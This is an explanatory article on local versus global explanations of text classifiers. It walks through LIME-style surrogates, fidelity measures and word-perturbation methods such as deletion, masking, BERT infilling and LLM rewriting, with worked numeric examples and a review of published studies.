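# Local versus Global Explanations of Text Classifiers by Word-Level Perturbation

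## What is the difference between a local and a global explanation of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and not spam, and a sentiment classifier might label film reviews as positive or negative. In the usual design, which Martens and Provost describe in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, the classifier gives a text a score for how likely it is to belong to a class, then compares that score with a threshold to choose the label. Mathematically, the classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns a score f(x). The score is usually a probability or a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds. A logit is zero at even odds and positive when the class is more likely than not.

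The function a text classifier uses to compute a score is rarely short enough to read. Even a simple classifier that adds up word weights may have tens of thousands of them, and most of the numbers inside a neural network correspond to no particular word. An explanation is a shorter description of how the score depends on the words. A global explanation aims to describe the classifier's behaviour on all the texts it may receive, while a local explanation covers only one text and variations on it.

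Both kinds of explanation can come from treating the classifier as a black box. A person submits a text, reads the score, then changes the text and submits it again, without looking inside the program. Each submission is called a query. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) extracted decision trees from neural networks this way and noted that the same procedure would work on other opaque systems. Methods that read a network's gradients or attention weights need access to its internals.

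### One review, explained twice

Take the six-word review "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*. Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives it a logit of +5, which is firmly positive. (This number and the others in the example are invented.)

The simplest global explanation of such a classifier is a list of the words with the largest weights. "Wonderful" might have a weight of +2.1 and "impress" +0.8, while "worst" has −2.6, "fails" −1.4 and "never" −0.5. Another option is a small decision tree, which might label a review negative if it contains "worst", positive if it contains "wonderful" but not "worst", and so on through a few more branches. The list shows how the classifier tends to treat these words, but it gives the wrong label for this review. The weights of "never", "fails" and "impress" add up to −1.1, which is negative,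 while the classifier's own output was +5.

A local explanation starts from one review, the reference sentence. The explainer makes variants of it by removing, masking or replacing some of its words. A mask records which words changed, with a 1 for each word that stays and a 0 for each word that doesn't. The full review, "Her acting never fails to impress", has the mask 111111, and "Her acting fails to impress" has the mask 110111. Six words allow 2⁶ = 64 masks. The neighbourhood is the set of variants that a method considers, with the weight it gives to each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known local methods, which samples variants at random and gives more weight to those close to the original. To keep the arithmetic short, the neighbourhood here has four variants of equal weight, which differ only in whether they keep "never"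 and "fails".

| Variant | Mask | Classifier's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 111111 | +5 | +3 |
| Her acting fails to impress | 110111 | −1 | +1 |
| Her acting never to impress | 111011 | −1 | +1 |
| Her acting to impress | 110011 | +1 | −1 |

The last column comes from a surrogate, a simple model built to imitate the classifier. Its output is a starting value plus a weight for every word that is present. LIME and several of its relatives use the same kind of surrogate, as van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) explain in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*.

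g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here m₁ to mₙ are the digits of the mask and w₁ to wₙ are the word weights. For the four variants above, the formula of this form that comes closest to the classifier has a starting value of −1 and weights of +2 each for "never" and "fails". Those two weights are the local explanation. "Fails" counts against a review in the global list but in favour of this one. The two are consistent because the list describes a tendency over many reviews, while the local weight describes the effect of removing the word from this sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the other way round.

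### How closely the surrogate follows the classifier

Whether the two weights are any good is a separate matter. Fidelity is the closeness with which a surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on a stated set of texts. For scores, the common measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate ÷ variance of the classifier's output)

The four classifier scores average +1. Their distances from that average are 4, −2, −2 and 0, and the squares add up to 24. The surrogate's errors on the four scores are 2, −2, −2 and 2, and their squares add up to 16. So R² = 1 − 16/24, or about 0.33. Dividing both sums by four, to get the mean squared error and the variance, doesn't change the ratio. A surrogate that matched every score would have an R² of 1. One that ignored the words and always predicted +1 would have an R² of 0, and one with a larger squared error than that would have a negative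 R². Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generalises this to a comparison with any stated reference predictor, such as the constant average.

The other common measure is the percentage of texts to which the surrogate and the classifier assign the same label. Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity this way, and *Learning to Explain* (2025) applies the same measure to large language models that classify reviews. With a threshold of zero, the surrogate in the table agrees with the classifier on only one of the four variants, the untouched review, even though its R² is positive. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure and which texts were used.

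*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical test: an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who had only the two weights would expect "Her acting fails to impress" to come out positive, and it doesn't. The trouble is an interaction, an effect of two or more words together that isn't the sum of their separate effects. Adding one term for the pair repairs the surrogate:

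g = 1 − 2 × never − 2 × fails + 8 × (never and fails together)

This version matches all four scores, as any formula with four free numbers could, but it is also much closer to how a person reads the sentence. Each word alone lowers the score, and the pair raises it. Kang and colleagues use the sentence to show that methods that give one weight per word assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while their method, SPEX, identifies the pair.

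Kang and colleagues define R² over every possible mask of a text. A 30-word review has about a billion masks, so they estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per text.

For a global surrogate, the stated set of texts is much wider, ideally everything the classifier might receive, and there is a trade-off between fidelity and brevity. Martens and Provost tried to copy a classifier that screens web pages for adult content, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. A decision tree of 327 nodes agreed with the classifier on only 87% of pages, and pruning the tree reduced the agreement further. A list of the highest-weighted words needed more than 2,000 entries to explain even half of the classifier's decisions.

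Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, report better figures for a sentiment classifier trained on IMDb film reviews. A tree with 20 rules agreed with the classifier on 88% of labels with a vocabulary of the 10 most common words, and on 76% with 10,000 words. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of words passed through a curve, agreed on about 99%. That figure is less impressive because the classifier was itself a weighted sum of words, so the regression had nearly the same form. With 10,000 weights, the regression was hardly easier to read than the classifier.

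Outside text, global surrogates can approximate a model closely. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes surrogates, written by a language model, that reproduced the log-odds of 32 clinical models with a mean R² of 0.976, using a median of 128 terms. A human analyst's surrogates reached 0.959 with 42 terms.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the global explanation matches the classifier perfectly, but not if it only matches on average. A tree that agrees with the classifier on 87% of pages disagrees with it on roughly one page in eight, and a reader can't tell from the 87% whether the page on the screen is one of them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes how a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently, and texts containing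 "never fails" are a small region of that kind.

### Who asks which question

A local explanation describes why a classifier gave a particular text its label, while a global explanation describes how the classifier assigns labels in general. For example, an actress's agent who finds a glowing review labeled "negative" would want a local explanation, while a studio considering running the classifier on a million reviews would want a global one.

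Martens and Provost sort applications by which decisions someone must be able to justify. In credit scoring, regulators often require that every decision the system could make be justifiable, often before the system goes into use. This calls for a global explanation. They report that in practice the industry accepts only linear models with a few well-understood variables, even where a more complicated model predicts better. They exclude such systems from the scope of their method, which explains one document at a time.

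In many other applications, including fraud detection and most document classification, people question only some decisions, such as when a customer disputes one or a developer is investigating an error. Other systems advise a person, such as an auditor, who needs a reason for each decision the system actually makes, but not for those it might have made about documents it never received. Local explanations suit both cases.

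In Martens and Provost's own case study, one classifier matters to several groups of people. Advertisers pay to keep their ads off objectionable pages, and the staff who deal with them must explain why a particular page lost its ads. Managers have to approve the classifier before it goes live, and they worry about how many harmless pages it will block. Developers want to find out what is wrong with it, but Martens and Provost argue that a global view, based on overall descriptions and aggregate statistics, may not show them exactly what to fix.

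In interviews for *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) also found that the general account was wanted by people in quality control, people able to adjust the model or its data, and users with a background in AI or analytics. Many of the "how does it work?" questions they collected were only about the top features or whether the system used a certain feature. One participant couldn't imagine a busy doctor stopping to read more about the AI. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), users want to know how a system works while they are learning to use it, and why it did a particular thing once they are using it. Regulators tend to want the general account. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) likens the documentation that the European AI Act, then a proposal, would require for high-risk systems to the leaflet in a box of medicine.

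Cesarini and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 42 people recruited online, who labelled film reviews as positive or negative under time pressure, with and without an explanation. The local explanations helped more with speed, but people liked the global ones better. On a scale of 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.04 for the global word list from the logistic regression and 2.55 for LIME's local weights. Asked which of four explanations they trusted most, 27 of 39 people chose the global word list and 2 chose LIME. Participants judged the reviews and never had to predict the classifier's output, so the study can't settle which kind gives a better understanding of the classifier. Some explained their trust by saying the words were "really related to the movie", which is a reason to think the words suit film reviews but not that the classifier uses them.

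### A right explanation of a wrong classifier

Martens and Provost distinguish explaining how the world works from explaining how the model works, a distinction these participants missed. Suppose a cruder classifier labeled "Her acting never fails to impress" negative because it counts "fails" against every review. A correct local explanation would put a large negative weight on "fails", accurately describing the classifier even though the classifier misjudged the sentence. Burger notes that a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a model's errors, so one has to check fidelity and real-world accuracy separately. Craven and Shavlik had already reported them in separate columns. On heart-disease data, their network was right in 84.5% of test cases, and the tree they extracted agreed with the network in 94.1% but was right in only 81.8%.

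The best-known example from text comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of messages it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one message put heavy weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd, but it accurately described what the classifier did. The fault was in the data and was not visible from the classifier's accuracy.

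An odd-looking word doesn't always mean the classifier is at fault, though. In Martens and Provost's study, "welcome" turned up as evidence that a web page had adult content. Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, so the classifier had picked up a real pattern, even though the word looks as arbitrary as "Posting". The word weights don't distinguish the two cases, so somebody had to look at the pages.

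## How are the variants made, and do unnatural ones mislead?

All four variants of "Her acting never fails to impress" in the earlier example came from deletion, and one of them, "Her acting never to impress", isn't English. The classifier returns a score for it anyway. Researchers disagree about whether that score reveals anything about how the classifier treats real reviews, and most of the newer ways of making variants are attempts to avoid the problem. They also change the question, though. The table shows what six methods might do to the word "never". (The variants are invented, and "blank" stands for a mask token, a special symbol that marks a hidden word.)

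| Method | Possible variant | Question about "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Her acting fails to impress | What if the word were absent? |
| Mask token | Her acting (blank) fails to impress | What if the word were hidden? |
| Replacement from a list | Her acting always fails to impress | What if this other word stood here? |
| Filling by a masked language model | Her acting rarely fails to impress | What if a likely word stood here? |
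| Filling by a large language model | Her acting often fails to impress | What if a word written to order stood here? |
| Sampling from a latent space | Her singing never fails to impress | What if the review were a similar one? |

### An absent word or a different word

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time. The weight of word i is the fall in the score:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

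With the invented scores from before, "never" gets 5 − (−1) = 6. LIME also deletes words, but usually many at once.

Replacing a word can give it a very different weight than deleting it does. Suppose a classifier treats these sentences as a person would. Deleting "never" or replacing it with "often" turns the review negative, so the word looks crucial. Replacing it with "rarely" leaves the review positive, so "never" hardly seems to matter. All of these results are correct. A deletion weight describes the presence of a word, but a replacement weight compares the word with its substitute, so it means little unless the reader knows the substitute.

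A mask token hides a word but keeps its position. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes hiding "green" in "He is a green hand" and argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unlike the training data. That seems optimistic, because although language models such as BERT learn by filling in masked words, a classifier built on BERT normally trains on complete texts. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids mask tokens for models that generate text from left to right, because masking makes them produce degenerate outputs.

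There are also several possible stand-ins, such as a mask token, an "unknown word" token or a padding token. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *MASE* that nobody had verified whether explanations stay consistent when the stand-in changes. Their method avoids the choice by adding noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, but this requires access to the network's first layer, which someone querying a black box doesn't have.

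Replacing a word with one from a list makes the comparison explicit. *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) uses such replacements to look for words that don't matter. For example, it could change "republicans" to "democrats" to check whether a hate-speech classifier reacts to political affiliation. The method ranks words by how much the score falls when each is deleted, starting with the least important. For each word, it looks up an opposite or another member of the same category in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, or asks ChatGPT for one. It changes "The children listened to jazz all day" to "The children listened to rock all day", for instance. It keeps a replacement only if the label stays the same, the probability moves by at most 0.05 and the sentence remains similar enough.

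Nguyen and colleagues present the result as a "no matter what" explanation, but one harmless swap can't show that the score would hold for every allowed replacement. The search discards the swaps that changed the score, so a reader who sees only the successful example may think the classifier is less sensitive to replacements than it is.

Another way to find substitutes is to take words whose embeddings are close to the original word's, but it is hard to choose how close they must be. In one common set of embeddings, Nguyen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.4 between "Monday" and "Tuesday", 1.3 between "republicans" and "democrats", and 3.9 between "pretty" and "ugly". A radius wide enough to find "ugly" from "pretty" would also include many irrelevant words around "Monday". A small distance doesn't guarantee a similar meaning either, since "republicans" and "democrats" are fairly close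 but name opposing parties.

### The trouble with "movie bad"

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the objection to deletion with "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". The classifier learned from natural text, so its output for "movie bad" may be unreliable, and a surrogate fitted to unreliable outputs will be unreliable too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a model extrapolates on inputs far from its training data.

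Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, imagine a classifier that identifies the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. It labels "The food was nice" as positive, but switches to negative if "was" is deleted. An explanation based on deletion would make "was" look like an important sign of a positive review, although the classifier labels every natural review correctly.

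In that example the explanation describes something real, because the classifier changes its prediction when the verb is removed. It misleads only a reader who takes it as a claim about natural reviews. Whether broken variants are a problem therefore depends on which texts the reader cares about. If the classifier will also receive search queries and hurried text messages, "movie bad" may be an ordinary input.

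Whether unnatural variants mislead also depends on the classifier. Rychener and colleagues accept that deletion suits classifiers that only count individual words, since these ignore grammar. Even a neural network may have learned from incomplete sentences during training. SST-2, a film-review dataset used in many of these studies, contains phrases as well as full sentences, though the phrases are mostly grammatical.

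Rychener and colleagues tested how unusual the variants are by making two altered versions of each of 10,000 Wikipedia snippets. One version lacked a random sentence, and the other lacked as many random words as that sentence contained. They compared BERT's embeddings of the altered and original texts using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of points must be moved to match another. The distance was 8.6 for the texts with missing words and 4.1 for those with a missing sentence. In a second test, they trained a program to tell altered texts from originals by their embeddings. It did much better when five words were missing than when a sentence was missing, on Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit comments and New York Times articles. Deletion clearly changes the embeddings in a detectable way, but these tests don't show that the change leads to wrong labels.

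Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, looked at the labels directly. They used BERT-based classifiers on three datasets: SST (film reviews), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and MultiRC (questions about a passage, averaging about 299 tokens, each a word or part of a word). The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for different kinds of variants.

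| Variants | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting one token lowers the classifier's accuracy slightly, and replacing it with a fluent alternative lowers it almost as much. Accuracy falls much further on LIME's variants, which lose half their tokens on average, but this doesn't prove that ungrammatical text confuses the classifier. If "The movie was bad" loses the word "bad", no classifier could recover the right label, however well it handled broken grammar. The drop in accuracy combines the effects of lost evidence and broken grammar, and the objection to unnatural variants concerns only the grammar.

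### Deleting whole sentences

One way to make the variants more natural is to delete whole sentences instead of words. Rychener and colleagues' method, GUTEK, removes as few sentences at a time as possible and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. The variants read naturally, and there are far fewer to try than when deleting words.

Rychener and colleagues tested GUTEK on QUACKIE, a benchmark where a classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The sentence with the answer counts as the correct explanation. To compare GUTEK with LIME, they added up LIME's word weights within each sentence. On Wikipedia passages, with 10 variants per passage, GUTEK scored 88.55 out of 100 for identifying the sentence with the answer. LIME scored 37.70 with 10 variants and 58.04 with 100.

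This test suits GUTEK well because the correct explanation is always a whole sentence, and LIME had to estimate well over a hundred word weights from as few as 10 variants. The benchmark also assumes that the classifier relies on the sentence with the answer, which is plausible but not certain. The result is good evidence for using sentences to find which part of a long passage matters when queries are limited. It is weaker evidence that ungrammatical variants were LIME's main problem, since LIME improved so much with more of these variants.

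Larger units also make explanations coarser. In a negative film review, LIME highlighted "worst", while GUTEK highlighted the whole sentence, which showed that "worst" referred to the villain rather than the screenplay. That context helps a reader, but GUTEK can't identify which word in the sentence moved the score. For a one-sentence review, it can compare only the full review with an empty text. Rychener and colleagues suggest using words as the units for short texts such as tweets, and perhaps paragraphs for very long ones.

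### Filling the gap with BERT

Another response keeps words as the unit but fills the gaps. In 2020, Siwon Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization, which uses BERT to suggest words for a gap. The method tries each suggestion in the classifier and averages the outputs, giving more weight to likelier words:

average score = Σ p(w | the other words) × f(the sentence with w in the gap)

The original word's weight depends on how far the real score is from this average, with both expressed as log-odds. Kim and colleagues reported that this worked better than replacing words with zeros or an "unknown word" token. Pham and colleagues reproduced the numbers but found a problem with the test that produced them.

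The test removes the words that an explanation ranks highest, up to 20% of the text, and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Kim and colleagues had removed words by replacing them with BERT's top suggestion, the same operation used by their explanation, input marginalization. Pham and colleagues added an explanation based on plain deletion and ran the test with both replacement and deletion. On SST-2, input marginalization scored better when the test replaced words (0.4922 versus 0.5065), and plain deletion scored better when the test deleted them (0.4241 versus 0.4732). Each explanation did best on the test that matched it, so neither result shows which is better.

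They then used tests that avoid this bias. One, called ROAR, removes the top-ranked words from the training examples as well and trains new classifiers on what is left. If the explanation found informative words, the new classifiers should do badly. Removing the 10% of words ranked highest by plain deletion lowered accuracy from 92.62% to 74.59%. Accuracy fell to 76.22% when input marginalization ranked the words, and to 89.22% when the words were chosen at random. Plain deletion's small advantage over input marginalization was statistically significant in that setting, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the other five.

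Plain deletion also matched the words people had highlighted better than input marginalization did. On SST, the overlap (shared words divided by all words chosen by either the person or the method) was 0.2756 for plain deletion and 0.2377 for input marginalization. A final test scrambled the classifier's last layer, which ought to change the explanation considerably. On SST-2, 71% of plain deletion's weights changed sign, compared with only 62% of input marginalization's.

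More natural text didn't help, partly because deleting one token does little damage in the first place, as the table above shows. The method also has a flaw. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT assigns a probability of about 0.98 to "stepping" when that word is missing. The original score therefore makes up almost all of the average score, and the weight of "stepping" is close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. On a probability scale, the two scores can't differ by more than about 0.02.

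This is a serious problem, because BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on SST and 65% on MultiRC. "Fails" in "never fails to impress" is probably also easy to guess. Input marginalization confuses how much information a word adds with how much the classifier depends on it. An easily guessed word adds little information for a reader who knows the rest of the sentence, but the classifier may still depend on it heavily.

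The results for LIME were different. Pham and colleagues replaced all the missing words in LIME's variants with BERT's top suggestions, using 1,000 variants per text. The new explanations did better on the retraining tests, where deleting the top 20% of words made accuracy fall further, to 72.22%, compared with 75.30% for ordinary LIME. They agreed slightly less with human highlights, with an overlap of 0.3170 against 0.3193.

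So infilling seems to help when half the words are missing, but only by one of the two measures. Retraining is also a limited measure, because it shows how much information about the label the chosen words gave a new classifier, and the original classifier may have relied on other words.

### Writing new sentences

Filling gaps leaves most of the sentence in place, while other methods write whole new sentences similar to the original. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one turns a text into a short list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into text. Ideally, similar texts lie close together in the space of all these lists, called the latent space, so moving a short distance from the original and turning the new list back into text should produce a similar text.

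XPROAX moves towards the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes:

1. It finds the real texts nearest to the reference sentence that have the opposite label.
2. It generates points on lines between pairs of these texts and keeps the ones that decode to texts with the opposite label.
3. It generates more points between those and the reference sentence, and decodes them into new variants.
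4. It repeats the process from the closest opposite-label variants until it stops finding closer ones or reaches a limit.

Finally, XPROAX fits a weighted sum of words to the nearest variants of each label. Because the variants contain new words, the explanation does too. In one example, a classifier labelled "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed the error to the word "worth". XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which didn't appear in the review, and replacing "n't" with "not" did reverse the label. The classifier handled "not" correctly but missed "n't", a difference that deleting words from the review could not have shown.

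Cai and colleagues also compared the methods on very short reviews. For "great food", LIME gave "great" a weight of 0.70 and "food" −0.24, while XPROAX gave them 0.69 and 0.05. For "bad food", which the classifier confidently labeled negative, LIME gave "bad" only 0.04, while XPROAX gave it 0.43. They suggest that LIME had too few distinct variants to learn from, since a two-word review allows only four masks. If that's right, the problem here is too few variants rather than unnatural ones, because "great" and "food" are both plausible in a restaurant review.

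The drawback is that the autoencoder is itself a black box. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, tested a revised version of the method with an autoencoder that was worse at reproducing its input. For the review "stay the hell away from this book", the variants now included "where s roy with the rest?" They also edited the test reviews according to the explanations and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. With the worse autoencoder, the average fall shrank from 0.567 to 0.332, although the classifier hadn't changed. The paper also describes a second method, which edits words using visible counts of which words occur together. Its sentences are clumsier, but it did about as well in most of the paper's comparisons.

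They also report a better surrogate fit than LIME's, with a mean R² of 0.928 for the autoencoder method and 0.827 for LIME on Amazon review titles with a random forest classifier. But the two methods fit their surrogates on different sets of texts, so the higher figure may only mean that the autoencoder's variants were easier to fit. The autoencoder method also took about 17 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 for LIME.

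Large language models can write new sentences without a specially trained autoencoder. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate variants with a wider vocabulary than the original, guided by the classifier's outputs so that they cover every class. This addresses a weakness of deletion. If every shortened version of a review remains positive, the variants give little evidence of what would make it negative.

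Mihaila and colleagues object that free paraphrase changes too much at once. If "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes "She was dull throughout" and the score falls, we can't tell from that variant how much "never" contributed, because the vocabulary, syntax and tone have all changed. A surrogate might separate these effects given enough varied paraphrases, but the effects of words that tend to change together would still be hard to distinguish.

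### One mask, one text

LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues' own method, is meant to produce fluent variants without this confusion. For each mask, a large language model writes one text, filling the masked positions and leaving every other word unchanged. The model writes 20 variants of each reference sentence, half with instructions to preserve the classifier's label ("neutral" filling) and half to push towards another label ("boundary" filling). LIME-LLM then fits a surrogate as LIME does, but measures closeness to the original by meaning as well as wording.

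The test set had 150 sentences, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The BERT classifiers had labelled all of them correctly. Mihaila and colleagues compared each method's word weights with the words that people had marked as important, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random weights would score 0.5. The competing methods included SHAP, which is also based on removing words, and integrated gradients, which uses the network's gradients.

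| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first in every column, but 0.598 isn't far above chance, and on SST-2 it leads integrated gradients by only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences. On a related measure that gives more weight to precision, integrated gradients did better on SST-2 and HateXplain. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 also lowered LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 to 0.578.

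LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, well below the 0.5 or so expected from a method with no signal. This conflicts with Mihaila and colleagues' explanation that deletion gives no signal on CoLA because the variants are broken. Reversing LIME's ranking of the words would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM, and doing the same on HateXplain would give 0.664, which would also be the best score in the column. LIME's weights evidently contained a good deal of information about which words people would mark, but in the wrong direction. That might be a real effect of deletion or a result of how the evaluation handled positive and negative weights. Either way, the reported 135% improvement on CoLA is a poor guide to how much fluent text helps.

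A larger problem is that an explanation can agree with people without being faithful to the classifier. A correct explanation of the newsgroup classifier would highlight "Posting" and score lower here as a result. Using only sentences the classifier labels correctly doesn't remove the problem, since a classifier can be right for a bad reason. According to the paper's appendix, a language model drafted the highlights for SST-2 and CoLA before people checked them. LIME-LLM also tends to mask words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words, before prompting for a change of label. Some of its agreement with people may therefore come from the language model's selection of important words.

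Infilling, unlike deletion, can also produce different texts from the same mask. For example, the mask 111011 could produce "Her acting never ceases to impress" or "Her acting never manages to impress", which have opposite meanings. The surrogate's only input is the mask, so it can't represent the difference. Generating one text per mask hides the contradiction, but the weight of "fails", the replaced word, still depends on which replacement the language model chose.

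LIME-LLM is at least practical. It needed one call to the language model per sentence and took 58 minutes for all 150 sentences, while LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and took 11 hours. LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked paraphrases of toxic text.

### The same explanation, tested two ways

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of operation matters when checking an explanation. They kept the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then compared the resulting score with the scores from 50 random selections of the same size. The "win rate" is the share of random selections that the explanation beats.

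In their example, the text is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". This explanation beats 92% of random selections when the other words are deleted, and 68% when they are replaced, giving "gorgeous a seductive an".

Across seven language models and four English datasets, switching between deletion and replacement moved the result across the study's threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest gap was for a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so an explanation that looked good by the first test was worse than random by the second. For the same model on long IMDb reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate, at 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion.

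These explanations came from attention weights and gradients, so the figures don't apply directly to LIME. The replacement texts weren't fluent either (e.g. "gorgeous a seductive an"), so the study can't show that natural variants give the right answer. It does show that two reasonable ways of removing words can give very different results for the same explanation. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting the results from both. For a Qwen model on e-SNLI, for example, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, and their agreement is much better evidence than either number alone.

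They also checked whether explanations that people would agree with were more faithful to the model. In three models on e-SNLI, the correlation between the win rate and the overlap with human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they couldn't rule out a weak relationship, but they would have detected a strong one. This is a good reason not to treat LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC scores as a measure of fidelity.

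## Why is a classifier simpler to describe around one sentence?

The variants are a tiny part of the texts the classifier might receive, whichever way a method makes them. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a Python implementation of LIME, gives the usual reason for accepting this limit, which is that approximating a classifier for every possible text may be hard or impossible, but approximating it near one text "often works well".

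A classifier may be simpler to describe around one sentence because the sentence has far fewer variants than there are possible texts, and because the score depends on the words in a simpler way within this smaller set. Having fewer variants doesn't guarantee this simpler dependence, and some classifiers don't have it.

### Counting the texts

Take a vocabulary of 30,000 words and texts of exactly 20 words. The number of possible texts is

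30,000²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸⁹

Nearly all possible word sequences are gibberish, but the classifier would return a score for every one. A single 20-word sentence has only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 masks, because each word is either kept or deleted. If a method instead replaces words, with four substitutes for each, every position has five options, which gives 5²⁰ variants, or about 9.5 × 10¹³.

At 1,000 queries a second, a computer could try every mask in about 17 minutes. Trying every combination of substitutes would take about 3,000 years. Longer texts have too many masks to try even without substitutes. A 300-word review has 2³⁰⁰ masks, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of possible 20-word texts. So the neighbourhood of a long review is small only compared with the set of all long reviews.

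Fewer things can also vary around one sentence, which matters more to a reader. Martens and Provost argue against global explanations of document classifiers on the grounds that these classifiers typically have between 10⁴ and 10⁶ variables, one for each word or phrase in the vocabulary. People usually interpret a linear model by reading its coefficients, which is impractical with so many. An extracted decision tree with thousands of variables isn't readable either, and even when a short tree gives a document the same label as the classifier does, there may be a more precise explanation of that label.

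They note that the median dataset in a popular collection of machine-learning test problems has 18.5 variables. A 20-word sentence has about as many, with one on-off variable per word. Their explanations often needed only about a dozen words.

If a classifier adds up word weights, its description around one sentence is simpler only because it contains fewer weights. The classifier is a weighted sum either way. Most of the vocabulary is absent from any given document, so most of the weights don't affect its score. A list of 73,730 weights shrinks to 20, and the shorter list is exact for every mask of the sentence.

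In a neural network, though, the switches could combine in very complicated ways, and knowing that a sentence has 20 of them doesn't show how they do.

### How context can remove an interaction

There is good reason to expect simpler combinations near one text, though, because much of the context stays the same. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), an early study of review classification, gives the example of "unpredictable", which is praise in a film review that mentions an "unpredictable plot" but a complaint in a car review that mentions "unpredictable steering".

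Let w be 1 if a review contains "unpredictable" and 0 if it doesn't. Let t be 1 for a film review and 0 for a car review. If the word moves the score by an amount a, up for films and down for cars, then

f = a·w·t − a·w·(1 − t)

Multiplying this out gives f = 2a·w·t − a·w. The product w·t is an interaction, so no weighted sum of w and t can reproduce the score. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. The scores are a for a film review with the word, −a for a car review with it, and 0 for both kinds of review without it. The closest weighted sum gives "unpredictable" a weight of zero, because its two effects cancel, and explains only half of the variance. A global word list would therefore leave out a word that affects every review it appears in.

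Now suppose that we only want to explain one film review. Every variant is still a film review, so t = 1 and the formula becomes

f = a·w·1 − a·w·0 = a·w

The interaction is gone, so a single word weight describes the score exactly. The same steps give −a·w around a car review. Each local explanation is correct and much simpler than the global formula, although the classifier is the same.

This only works if t really stays fixed. A classifier usually has no separate input for the topic and has to pick it up from the words, which a mask can remove. Take the phrase "an unpredictable plot" and hide "plot". The classifier now has no sign of whether the text is about a film or a car. If it treats the two as equally likely, t is in effect ½, and the score is ½a·w − ½a·w = 0. With p for the mask digit of "plot", the scores for all four masks fit

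f = a·w·p

The interaction therefore reappears inside the local explanation. Removing either word lowers the score by a, and so does removing both. Leave-one-out would give each word a weight of a, so the two weights would add up to 2a, twice the words' combined effect.

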